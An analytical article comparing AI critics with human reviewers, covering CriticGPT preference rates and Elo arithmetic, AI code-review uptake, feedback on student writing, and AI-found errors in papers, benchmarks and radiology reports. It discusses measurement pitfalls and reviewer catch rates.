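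The share of review comments counted as useful depends heavily on the measure. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, counted a comment as useful if a person had marked its discussion thread as resolved or had said that the issue was fixed. By this measure, 71% of comments from three AI tools (37,512 of 53,086) were useful. But developers can mark a thread as resolved without changing anything, and *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) treats applying an edit, closing a thread and repairing the problem as separate outcomes. Company studies have the same problem. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) notes that they differ mainly in what they treat as evidence of usefulness, from the time it takes to close a comment to whether a reviewer forwarded it to the author.

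| Study | What counts as uptake | AI tools | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | A later change addressed the comment | 0.9–19.2% | 60% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Developers adopted the suggested code | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Zhong and colleagues | A related change followed a comment on human-written code | 24.5% | 47.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | The developer's reply accepted the comment | 36.4% | – |
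| Cynthia and colleagues | A person marked the thread resolved or said the issue was fixed | 71% | – |

Only comparisons within a row are very informative. In the three rows that include human reviewers, developers acted on human comments much more often than on AI comments. This is decent evidence that the human comments were more useful to them, but weaker evidence about how many AI comments were false.

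Someone has to check a model's comments directly to tell which are false alarms. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 pull requests that people had already reviewed. It raised many issues that the people had not, and about 40% of these were meaningful. The newest agents may do considerably better, judging by PROBE's 84% figure for unlisted findings, though developers may not care about every real bug.

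### What a false alarm costs

The most obvious cost is the time somebody spends refuting it. If every comment takes about the same time to check, then

time per useful comment = time per check ÷ share of comments that are useful

Suppose that checking a suggestion takes five minutes and that adoption roughly indicates usefulness. At the adoption rates from Zhong and colleagues, a developer would spend about 30 minutes for each useful suggestion from an AI tool and about 9 minutes for each one from a person. Thirty minutes is well worth spending to prevent a security breach, but not to improve a variable name.

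Assuming that real and false alarms take equally long to check probably understates the time spent on false ones. A reader can confirm a real bug by making the program fail once, but refuting a false one requires establishing that the program cannot fail in the way described. The reader may need to know how a server or an unfamiliar library behaves to do that.

False alarms can also make developers less willing to read the next comment. A filter might help. Lin and colleagues trained small language models to predict which CodeRabbit comments developers would reject, and the best model reached an F1 score of 76%. Such a filter will still let some bad comments through and hide some that developers would have accepted, so it also trades catch rate for precision.

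The other risk is that the reader believes the false alarm. In software development, builds and tests catch some of these mistakes, and the developer then undoes the change. Changes that work but make the code worse are harder to notice. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, the AI suggestions that developers adopted added more lines on average than the human ones and slightly increased the complexity of the code, while the human suggestions slightly reduced it. Extra lines can be useful, for example when they add a missing check, but routinely accepting them could make a project harder to maintain.

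RLHF has fewer safeguards against false alarms. If a rater believes an occasional one, it will do little damage among thousands of ratings, but a critic's mistakes may follow a pattern. If a critic objected to every function without elaborate error handling and raters agreed, the developer would train the model to write bloated code. McAleese and colleagues assume that helping raters catch more bugs will lead to a better model, but they warn that critics may introduce their own consistent biases into the ratings, which could make the trained model worse.

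## Which critiques raters prefer

To judge which critique is better, someone must decide how much catch rate and precision should each count. Researchers can leave that decision to raters by asking them which critique is better overall. The answers are quick to collect but hard to interpret, because raters also respond to length, layout and tone.

### From ratings to Elo scores

The judges in the CriticGPT study rated four critiques at a time, which gives six pairs to compare. Suppose a judge gives critique A an overall score of 6 out of 7, B and C a 4 each, and D a 2. A wins all three of its comparisons, while B beats D, loses to A and ties with C. McAleese and colleagues count a tie as half a win and half a loss, so B gets 1.5 wins out of 3. Adding up these results over many programs gives the preference rate between any two critics.

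A study with five or six critics produces a long list of such rates. Elo scores, a system best known from chess, condense the list into one number per critic. If critics A and B have scores R_A and R_B, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A computer searches for the scores that best fit all the recorded comparisons. Only the differences matter, so adding 100 points to every critic would change nothing. Solving the formula for the difference shows how large a lead corresponds to a preference rate *p*:

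R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

For a preference rate of 63%, p / (1 − p) is about 1.70 and its logarithm is 0.231, which gives a lead of about 92 points. For 80%, the ratio is 4 and the lead is about 241 points. The same increase in preference rate adds more points near the extremes, so going from 50% to 63% adds about 92 points, while going from 80% to 93% adds about 209.

Elo scoring assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. If A leads B by 92 points and B leads C by 92, the formula predicts that raters will prefer A to C about 74% of the time. If raters preferred C to A instead, no set of scores could represent all three preferences.

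A preference rate also doesn't measure how much better the preferred critique is. A critic that is slightly better every time gets 100%, while one that is far better half the time and slightly worse the other half gets 50%.

### People ahead in 2022, CriticGPT ahead in 2024

Saunders and colleagues compared critiques by OpenAI's best critic model of 2022 with critiques by people, and the people did better. Both looked for flaws in short summaries, each covering one aspect of a story or article. Contractors judged whether each critique was helpful. They also marked whether it was clearly and unambiguously helpful, to check that the model's critiques weren't being rated helpful for nitpicks.

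The critic model gave helpful critiques substantially less often than people, but more often than the baselines, which used a model trained in the style of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The test favoured people somewhat, because it used only summaries in which a person had found something to criticise. The model's critiques still helped contractors, who found about 50% more flaws when they saw them.

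Two years later, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of planted bugs to other contractors' critiques more than 80% of the time, a lead of over 241 Elo points. They also preferred prompted ChatGPT's critiques to the human ones, but by a smaller margin.

CriticGPT's lead was smaller on natural bugs, and published accounts differ on which critiques the 63% preference rate compares. According to the paper's abstract, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. According to OpenAI's announcement, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases, and The Decoder, a technology news site, repeated this version.

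Both versions are correct. The paper's appendix lists two separate comparisons on natural bugs that happen to round to the same number:

| Comparison on natural bugs | Preference rate | 69% confidence interval | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over contractors | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% | 91 |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% | 90 |

The intervals are narrower than the usual 95% intervals. At 95%, the first would run from roughly 58% to 67%, still clearly above an even split.

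If CriticGPT leads the contractors by 91 points and leads ChatGPT by 90, then ChatGPT and the contractors should be about level. So raters probably had no overall preference between ChatGPT's critiques of natural bugs and the contractors', although ChatGPT was clearly ahead on planted bugs.

### Why the result changed

It is tempting to conclude that models overtook people between 2022 and 2024. But the two studies differ in almost every respect:

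| | Saunders and colleagues | McAleese and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3 style | GPT-4 family |
| Training | Imitating critiques by contractors | RLHF on contractors' ratings, plus search |
| Work under review | Short summaries | Short Python programs |
| Errors | Flaws that people had found | Planted bugs, and natural bugs that people had found |
| People | Contractors from the pool that wrote the training critiques | Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience |
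| Question for raters | Is this critique helpful? | How good is it relative to the other three? |

The training method probably matters a good deal. The 2022 model learned to imitate contractors' critiques, so there was little reason to expect it to surpass them. RLHF doesn't impose that limit, because it rewards whatever critiques raters like, even ones a person wouldn't have written.

CriticGPT had an advantage in the test because the judges came from the same pool of contractors whose ratings had shaped its training. The human critics had no comparable training. Some of CriticGPT's lead may therefore come from having been trained on the preferences of raters like these.

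Critique training cannot explain the whole change, though. Neither the InstructGPT-style baselines nor prompted ChatGPT had any, yet the baselines did worse than people in 2022, while ChatGPT roughly matched people on natural bugs and beat them on planted ones. Better general models may explain the difference, but so may the change of task. Any careful reader can criticise a summary of a short story, whereas the code reviews sometimes required knowledge that the contractors lacked. Separating these causes would have required testing the 2024 models on the 2022 summaries, with the same kind of people and the same question.

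### Why a known bug makes raters agree

Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary code was better, but they agreed much more often when the code had a planted bug and the form described the bug.

A judge who has no description of the bug has to review the program before judging any critique of it. Two judges may notice different bugs, and each will favour the critique that mentions the bug they noticed. If neither notices anything, they have to decide whether the critiques' claims sound right. With a description, both judges can start by checking whether each critique mentions the described bug, which they can usually tell by reading it.

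The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the description because the two sets of programs also differed. The planted bugs were definite and fairly severe, but the ordinary code did not necessarily contain bugs like these. If a program has only vague weaknesses, judges may disagree about its critiques regardless of what is on the form.

Disagreement also affects the preference rate itself. Suppose a model's critique really is better in 80% of pairs, but judges pick the better critique only three times out of four. The observed preference rate will then be

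0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65%

Unreliable judges can therefore make a model's large advantage look modest. This may partly explain why CriticGPT's lead was smaller on natural bugs, although the judges had a bug description for those too.

Raters who are shown the known bug may give too little credit to a critique that finds a worse, unrecorded one. The catch rate has the same problem. Higher agreement among raters therefore doesn't guarantee a better judgement of the whole critique.

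McAleese and colleagues warn that style affects preference rates, so these rates may overestimate how good a model is. They add that contractors may struggle both to check a critique's claims and to notice what it has missed.

Raters can think well of critiques that contain errors. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which Balse et al. (2023) had teaching assistants rank explanations of bugs in 30 student programs without knowing who had written them. GPT-3.5's explanations had an average rank of 2.48, almost the same as the best teaching assistant's 2.45. Two experienced instructors then checked the model's explanations and found at least one incorrect statement in half of them.

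### Feedback on student writing

Teachers write critiques as part of their job, though their feedback also has to encourage students and suggest what to do next. Education researchers have compared teachers' feedback with models' feedback many times since 2023, and the results depend heavily on who judges.

People did better than GPT-3.5 in an early comparison by Steiss et al. (2024). Sixteen educators, most with more than 15 years' experience of teaching writing, and GPT-3.5 gave feedback on 200 school essays. The differences were modest, but the educators' feedback was rated higher for accuracy, clear directions, focus on essentials and supportive tone. GPT-3.5's was rated higher only for relating comments to the marking criteria.

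Chen and colleagues tested a much stronger model, OpenAI's o1, on a different kind of writing, in which students explained in plain English what a short piece of code does. For 90 of these explanations, the researchers collected 90 feedback messages from o1 and 270 from nine teaching assistants. Three of the researchers scored every message on five criteria, such as pointing out a flaw without giving away the answer. The model's average score was higher than the assistants', but one assistant often wrote the best feedback.

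A language model scored the same messages and rated its own feedback higher than the researchers did. A study that uses a model in place of human raters may therefore find a preference for model-written critiques that people don't share.

In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (Liu, Simion and colleagues, 2026), students in three university courses saw three pieces of feedback on their own work, without knowing the sources, and picked the one they liked best. GPT-4 wrote one, Llama 3.1 8B (a model small enough to run on a laptop) wrote another, and a teaching assistant or the instructor wrote the third.

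| Course | Students | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 8B | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory computer science | 176 | 30.1% | 54.5% | 15.3% |
| Operating systems | 80 | 15% | 61.25% | 23.75% |
| Writing about AI | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

These are shares of a three-way choice, so they are not directly comparable with CriticGPT's preference rates. Two models with a similar style may also have split the votes of students who liked that style.

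Students preferred the small model's feedback to GPT-4's, which is a reason to doubt that they were choosing the most accurate feedback. Their comments suggest that presentation mattered a lot. They praised headings, bold text and bullet points, and several in the introductory course treated length as a sign of usefulness. Other students complained that the models' feedback was generic or missed the point of their work. One noticed that, for a report on generative AI, Llama had recommended sources from the early 2010s, when hardly any relevant papers existed.

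The instructor of the writing course quoted students' own sentences and gave page numbers, and all seven respondents preferred this feedback. That is a very small sample, and all seven correctly recognised the instructor's feedback, so the comparison was not really blind. Still, the instructor's different method seems important. The researchers estimated that the instructor spent about 21 minutes per student and the assistants in the operating systems course about 15, and that difference hardly seems enough to explain such different results.

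Students and teachers can also prefer different comments by the same model. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) covers more than 20,000 essay drafts by English learners. Teachers largely approved of the model's comments, and students gave them more likes than dislikes, but the comments teachers rated highly were often not the ones students liked. The most engaged students gave a disproportionate share of the likes, so the likes may not represent the whole class.

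Models also comment on different things than instructors do. *SEFORA* (Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' feedback with 8,240 comments that instructors had written on college students' drafts. None of the 74 combinations of models and settings tested reached an F1 above 0.4 in matching the instructors' comments, and the match got worse as models wrote more. Comments that the instructor didn't make may still be good, but this result suggests that a student who prefers the longest feedback may be getting many points that an instructor would have left out.

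### Preferred feedback and useful feedback

In *Teacher, peer, or AI?* (2025), Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues randomly assigned 90 university students to receive feedback from a teacher, another student or a language model, and concealed the source. They measured both what the students thought of the feedback and how much their work improved.

The students rated the teachers' feedback as less fair and harder to accept than the other two kinds, and were less willing to revise in response to it. But the students who received it improved most in scientific argumentation and the formal quality of their writing. The model's feedback led to the smallest improvement overall. A developer who trained a critic on these students' ratings would have penalised the feedback that helped them most.

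The groups had only about 30 students each, so their exact order may not be reliable. A similar mismatch appears in *Generative AI offers more but students revise less*, a randomised study of 70 graduate students writing argumentative essays. Feedback from a model prompted to reason step by step scored higher on the researchers' rubric than teachers' feedback, but students revised less in response to it.

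These results do not mean that involving a model makes feedback less useful. The University of Michigan's *AI Helps Draft Better Feedback, But Human Oversight Remains Essential* describes a trial with 354 economics students, who revised their essays better when teaching assistants had used a model to help write the feedback. Morris and Maes's *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026) reports that Kaliisa et al.'s meta-analysis of 41 studies found no significant overall difference in learning between AI and human feedback, but large variation between studies.

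### When raters know the source

In most of the studies above, raters were not told who had written the feedback. Raters tend to think less of a model's feedback when they learn its source. The 73 students in *GenAI or Teacher?*, a 2026 conference paper, at first rated feedback from a model and a teacher similarly. After learning which was which, they rated the model's feedback lower and the teacher's higher.

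*Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used the same design with 91 students and added human feedback that a model had improved. Students generally found the model's feedback and the mixed feedback more useful and objective than purely human feedback. After learning the sources, they found only the model's feedback less genuine than before, and they still thought well of the mixed feedback.

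Students in these two studies rated the same feedback twice, so they may have guessed that the researchers expected them to change their minds. Random labels avoid this problem. Mertens et al. (2025) randomly labelled model-written messages "AI" or "teacher", and 73% of the participating teachers preferred the message labelled "teacher", according to *AI, Expert or Peer?* (Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues, 2025). The label alone produced this preference, which is equivalent to a lead of about 173 points on the Elo scale, nearly twice CriticGPT's lead over the contractors on natural bugs. The raters and tasks were very different, but revealing who wrote each critique could clearly skew a comparison of critics by a wide margin.

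Concealing the source doesn't stop raters from guessing. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) cites evidence that people find a message less supportive if they merely suspect AI was involved. In the experiment by Jacobsen and colleagues, 273 trainee teachers each received one message about a flawed learning goal for a mathematics lesson and had to guess whether an expert, a fellow student or a model had written it. They recognised the model's messages 36% of the time, barely better than the 33% expected by chance, and relied on length more than quality. They rated the model's messages more highly when they believed a person had written them.

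However, suspecting that a critique is AI-written does not always deter raters. In the operating systems course that Liu and colleagues studied, 49 of the 80 students preferred Llama's feedback and 61 later identified it as AI-written, so at least 30 did both. The students chose before anyone asked them about AI, so some may not have considered the source until they were asked.

Beliefs about the source may also affect how people rate feedback more than how they use it. In the study by Jacobsen and colleagues, the trainee teachers rated the feedback and then rewrote the learning goal. The researcher-coded quality of the feedback predicted how many of its suggestions they adopted, but their belief about who wrote it did not.

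Morris and Maes found that labelling feedback as human had some effect on behaviour in a programming tutorial with 148 participants. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the feedback, but the researchers told some participants that a human teaching assistant wrote it. Those who believed this, or were unsure, spent 0.61 standard deviations more time on the tasks than people who received equally delayed feedback with an AI label, but the difference missed the strict significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. The comparison also leaves out the 46% of the human-label group who didn't believe the label, so the groups were no longer purely random. Those who disbelieved it wrote less complex code than participants who knew from the start that the feedback came from AI.

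## Errors found in answers that people had rated flawless

The natural bugs in the CriticGPT study included only errors that raters had noticed. To look for errors that raters had missed, McAleese and colleagues ran a separate experiment on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless".

The version of CriticGPT without the search procedure critiqued each answer in a large subset of this data. Most of the answers were not code, although the critic had been specially trained on code. Whenever a critique identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique available. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. This process found hundreds of errors.

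In a replication, a second contractor who saw no critique gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of answers previously rated flawless.

The two percentages refer to different sets of answers, and the contractors behind the 24% had read a claim that each answer contained an error before they judged it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the critic made contractors four times better at finding errors.

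### How many answers did the critic flag?

The 24% is a share of the answers that the critic flagged, while the 6% is a share of flawless answers in general. To compare the totals, we need the flag rate, the share of answers in which the critic claimed to find a problem. McAleese and colleagues don't report it, so the flag rates below are assumptions. For 1,000 flawless answers,

problems confirmed = 1,000 × flag rate × 24%

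| | Answers a contractor reviews | Problems confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Critic flags 10% | 100 | 24 |
| Critic flags 25% | 250 | 60 |
| Critic flags 40% | 400 | 96 |
| Second look at every answer, no critic | 1,000 | 60 |

If the critic flags 400 of the 1,000 answers, its flags lead to 96 confirmed problems, compared with 60 from a second human review of all 1,000. The two methods find the same number of problems when the critic flags 25% of the answers, and the human review finds more when the critic flags fewer.

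The critic still looks useful for saving reviewing time. Even at a flag rate of 10%, contractors confirm a problem in about one of every four answers they review, instead of one in seventeen. This assumes that their confirmations are right and that reading the critique doesn't make a review much longer.

A developer can also raise the 24% by reviewing only the critiques that a reward model scores highly, though this would presumably leave more errors undiscovered. When McAleese and colleagues gave priority to critiques that their reward model scored highly, contractors were more likely to find a real problem and the critiques contained fewer false alarms.

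*IslamicTurathBench* (2026) is a set of test questions about the Islamic scholarly tradition. Automatic checks, some based on low scores by several models, flagged suspicious questions. Experts re-examined 462 and corrected 112, which is 24% of the questions they re-examined but only 3.2% of the whole set.

### What an accusation does to a reviewer

A critique can lead a contractor to confirm a real problem or to believe a false alarm, and the 24% could include both kinds of confirmation:

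24% = *s* × *t* + *a* × (1 − *t*)

Here *t* is the share of flagged answers in which the critique is right about a serious problem, *s* is the share of correct critiques that contractors confirm, and *a* is the share of wrong critiques that they also accept. Nobody measured *s* or *a*. If contractors confirm 90% of the correct critiques, then

| Wrong critiques accepted (*a*) | Flagged answers with a real problem (*t*) |
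|---|---|
| 0% | 27% |
| 10% | 17.5% |
| 20% | 6% |

If contractors believed one in five of the wrong critiques, only about 6% of the flagged answers would have the problem described, and most of the confirmations would be mistakes. There is no particular reason to think contractors accepted wrong critiques this often, but the published figures don't rule it out.

The 6% isn't the true error rate either, because an unaided second contractor will miss some errors and may mark down a sound answer by applying different standards than the first.

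### A test that would separate these effects

A better experiment would start with a random sample of answers that people had rated flawless, some flagged by the critic and some not. Domain experts would examine each answer from scratch, with plenty of time and without knowing whether the critic had flagged it. Their verdicts would show how many serious errors each group contains, including those the critic missed.

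Ordinary contractors would then review the same answers and randomly receive the critic's real critique, no critique, or an invented critique describing a plausible problem that the experts had ruled out. The share of invented critiques that contractors accept would directly measure *a*. Comparing flagged answers reviewed with and without the real critique would show how much the critique itself helps, separately from the critic's choice of which answers to review.

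Other studies have already used parts of this design. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that Alt et al. (2020) used disagreement between models to choose examples from a language dataset for trained annotators to re-check, and included a control sample. For *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, experts re-examined the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly and 20 that all 21 models answered correctly. They decided to remove two of these 40 questions and revise 19.

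*One note in three* (2026) comes closest to using invented critiques. Language models searched for errors in doctors' consultation notes drafted by AI scribes, and a panel of models accepted or rejected each finding. Clinicians then judged a sample of the findings without knowing what the panel had decided. They confirmed 32 of 33 accepted findings and agreed with all 13 rejections.

This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny and one of the paper's authors judged most of it. Models had also already rejected the refused findings, so those findings may have been easier to dismiss than a convincing false critique.

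*One note in three* also cites a company's preprint, Bergman et al. (2026), in which clinicians working without help reported errors at a rate of 6.2% and an automated reviewer reported them at a rate of 24.4%. The resemblance to the CriticGPT figures is a coincidence. Here both rates at least refer to the same notes, but we can't tell how much of the gap is errors the clinicians missed and how much is false alarms.

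### Mistakes in published papers

Stronger models have since found errors in work that had passed much stricter checks than a contractor's rating. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from two leading machine learning conferences and a journal. One GPT-5 call listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and inconsistent numbers, and a second call removed those it classified as false alarms.

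The researchers then checked all 316 remaining claims about 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They judged 86 of the confirmed mistakes, or 27% of all the claims, to be substantive, meaning they could change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. Because the 83% includes less serious mistakes, it is not comparable with the 24% in the CriticGPT study, which counted only problems that substantially lowered the rating. The checker had labelled at least one mistake in each of the 60 papers as potentially substantive, so an average paper may contain fewer mistakes.

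The people confirming the claims had built the checker and read its error reports, which raises the same worry as before. But mathematical mistakes can often be confirmed beyond doubt. One paper claimed that its method always gives different graphs (networks of connected points) different representations, as long as certain functions never map two inputs to the same output. The checker found a gap in the proof, and a reviewer then showed that the theorem itself was false.

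The counterexample takes two graphs, each with two unconnected points. The points carry the numbers 0 and 2 in one graph, and 1 and 3 in the other. The processing step swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, so it never confuses two inputs. The method then pools the numbers from before and after this step:

- 0 and 2 become 1 and 3, so the pool is {0, 1, 2, 3}.
- 1 and 3 become 0 and 2, so the pool is again {0, 1, 2, 3}.

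In one paper, two different graphs have the same representation, which readers can confirm without trusting the checker or the reviewer. In another, a faulty step in a probability argument invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

Many of the false alarms came from the software that converted the papers into text. In one case it dropped a square root, so the checker flagged as wrong a formula that was correct in the original paper. Others came from unusual notation, which the checker misread even though the paper had defined it.

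Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers to see what the checker would miss. The checker caught 60% of them.

The referees who accepted these papers were deciding whether to publish them, not certifying every formula, and most of the mistakes were too minor to affect that decision. The failed theorems are harder to excuse, though a referee with several papers to read can't be expected to work through every proof in an appendix.

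### Wrong answers in expert-written tests

Researchers test models on benchmarks, sets of questions with answer keys that experts wrote or approved. When a strong model's answers repeatedly differ from the key, this works like a very short critique, because one of the two must be wrong.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed up such disagreements in four physics benchmarks. Physics PhD students investigated 250 questions on which the benchmarks' scoring had marked GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. In 143 cases (57%), the question or its reference answer was faulty. In another 95, the model's answer was right but had been marked wrong, often because the model had written the same formula differently. The model had made a genuine error in only 12.

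Of the 98 disputed questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of expert-written questions meant to be extremely hard, 86 were faulty. One was to find the ratio of 1 − cos θ₁₄ to 1 − cos θ₃₄, where each θ is the angle between two stars. The answer key gave −√2, but a cosine is never more than 1, so the ratio can't be negative. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct.

The students saw an AI system's preliminary review along with each question, so it may have influenced them too. When two students labelled the same question, they agreed 71% of the time, and a third student resolved the disagreements.

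However, Ansari and colleagues also had experts examine every question in one benchmark and most of another, regardless of how the model had answered. The experts were supposed to outline their own approach to each problem before reading the reference solution. They found faults in 30 of 50 questions on condensed matter theory and in 21 of 56 research-level physics problems. These results are better evidence that faulty questions are common, because nobody had picked out the suspicious ones in advance.

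Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark whose typical problem takes a researcher several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). The 42% may include milder errors and ones that the human reviewers found themselves, so it doesn't measure how many of the flags were confirmed.

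| Study | Who checked | What they checked | Share with a confirmed fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | The study's authors | 316 claims by a GPT-5 checker | 83% |
| Ansari and colleagues | Physics PhD students | 250 questions that a model had "failed" | 57% |
| Ansari and colleagues | Condensed matter experts | All 50 questions in a benchmark | 60% |
| *IslamicTurathBench* | Subject experts | 462 automatically selected questions | 24% |
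| Epoch AI | Human reviewers, after an AI-assisted review | All 350 problems in FrontierMath | 42% |

### Why hard tests collect wrong answers

*Humanity's Last Exam* was designed to be hard for the models of its day, and a wrong answer key makes a question look hard because models that answer correctly are marked wrong. The high error shares therefore don't mean that experts get half of everything wrong.

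Suppose experts submit 100 questions, five of them with wrong answer keys, and the organisers keep only those where the models' answers don't match the key. If the models correctly answer 90% of the sound questions, about 9.5 sound questions and all five faulty ones remain. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% of the submissions to about a third of the test.

Something similar probably happened with the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, checked 321 of them with one of its agents and some independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation. Ríos traces the errors to the way the organisers selected questions. Scale AI, which helped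 create the exam, later put the error rate at 18% after its own checks.

The reviewers had little chance of catching these errors. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

Longer checks don't always produce a clear verdict. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam using expert review and repeated attempts by several models. They approved 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143, but could not settle the remaining 689.

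Rechecking answers can also introduce errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compared two independent corrections of the same 100 school mathematics questions. They differed on one question, where an expert had accidentally replaced a right answer with a wrong one. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), on the labels in a large image collection, warns against judging labels by whether models agree on them, because this could build the models' shared biases into the benchmark.

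### What a "flawless" rating is worth

A flawless rating means that one person looked at an answer and reported no fault. How much this tells us depends on how many faults that person would have caught. The 6% from the CriticGPT study allows a rough estimate. If the second contractor never marks down a sound answer, then

flawless answers with a serious problem = 6% ÷ second contractor's catch rate

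If the catch rate were 50%, about 12% of the answers rated flawless would have a serious problem. At 25%, the rate medical reviewers achieved on planted weaknesses in 1998, the figure would be 24%. A low catch rate is quite plausible, because errors that survive one rating tend to be hard to see. But some of the 6% surely reflects differences in taste, which would lower the estimate.

A single quick rating is weak evidence that an answer has no errors, especially when the answer is long or technical. It would help if developers recorded what the rater did, such as running the program or looking up a claim, along with the score.

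For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were passages Litvak had deleted, so even when several critics find nothing wrong with a paper, it may still lack something important.

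## How the choice of human baseline changes the result

A radiologist's report on an X-ray or scan is short and full of definite facts, so both people and models can check it for errors. In *Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, Gertz, Dratsch and colleagues (2024) took 200 reports from one institution and introduced 150 errors into half of them by omitting findings, inserting ones that did not belong, misspelling words and swapping left and right. GPT-4, two senior radiologists, two attending physicians (qualified but less senior) and two residents (still in training) then looked for the errors.

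GPT-4 found 124 errors, or 82.7%. The same experiment offers several human scores to compare this with:

| Human baseline | Errors found | GPT-4's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The best senior radiologist | 94.7% | −12.0 |
| Senior radiologists, on average | 89.3% | −6.7 |
| All six readers, on average | 83.1% | −0.4 |
| Attending physicians, on average | 80.0% | +2.7 |
| Residents, on average | 80.0% | +2.7 |

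Only the best reader's lead over GPT-4 was statistically significant. The title of the Radiological Society of North America's press release, *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), is accurate for the readers' average, and the text further down correctly reports that the best reader outperformed GPT-4.

One of the two senior radiologists found 142 errors. The pair averaged 134, so the other found about 126, or 84%, hardly more than GPT-4. Most of the senior radiologists' lead over GPT-4 therefore came from the first.

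Choosing the best of six readers after seeing the scores selects partly for luck. If all six had the same 83% chance of finding each error, the top score would still average about 87%. The best reader scored 94.7%, far above that, so this reader was almost certainly better than GPT-4 at the task.

Two readers per group are too few to support claims about residents or senior radiologists in general. The study's confidence intervals show how much a score might change with a different set of errors, but not with different radiologists. Some baselines are even smaller. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) describes a claim that an image classifier had surpassed human performance, based on a comparison with a single annotator.

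The result also depends on the type of report. On X-ray reports alone, GPT-4 found 85% of the errors, about as many as the seniors (86%) and significantly more than the attending physicians (78%) and residents (77%), according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging (2024).

### One reviewer or several

Hospitals sometimes have a second radiologist check a report, and journals usually send a paper to two or three referees. When people work like this, the relevant human score is the share of errors that at least one of them finds. If each of *k* reviewers finds an error with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

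chance that at least one finds it = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If reviewers find each error independently with probability *p* = 0.3, one reviewer finds 30% of the errors on average, two find 51%, and three find 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A model that finds 50% therefore finds more errors than any one reviewer, slightly fewer than any two combined, and clearly fewer than all three.

Real reviewers aren't independent, because some errors are hard for everyone. The panel's catch rate is then the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ over all the errors, where *pᵢ* is the chance that a reviewer finds error *i*. In the table below, each reviewer always finds 30% of the errors, and only the spread of difficulty changes:

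| How hard the errors are | One reviewer | Three reviewers together |
|---|---|---|
| Every error has a 30% chance of discovery | 30% | 66% |
| Half have a 50% chance, half 10% | 30% | 57% |
| Half have a 60% chance, half none | 30% | 47% |
| 30% are obvious to everyone, the rest invisible | 30% | 30% |

In the third case, the panel does worse than the model. If some errors are invisible to all three reviewers and the rest are equally easy to find, the model matches the panel when about 45% of the errors are invisible.

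Two human readers together may beat a model even if the second adds little to the first. If two residents each found 120 of the 150 errors in the radiology reports, the second would only have to find five of the 30 errors that the first missed for the pair to beat GPT-4's 124. If the residents' misses were independent, the second would be expected to find 24 of those 30, which would bring the pair to 96%. In the medical journal experiments, single referees found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, but two or three together would probably find more.

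A panel that reports everything its members find also includes all their false alarms. It could report only what a majority found, but with *p* = 0.3 and independent reviewers, at least two of the three would find a given error only 22% of the time, compared with 30% for one reviewer working alone. So a study that pools reviewers has to report whether it combined their findings or took a vote.

A majority vote is sometimes no more accurate than individual experts. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), experts predicted the winners of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users and measures which does better. Individual predictions were right 48.5% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 experts was right in 24 of 50 cases. The paper attributes this to errors the experts shared. But the same result could occur without shared errors, because a majority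 vote of people guessing independently would also be right about half the time.

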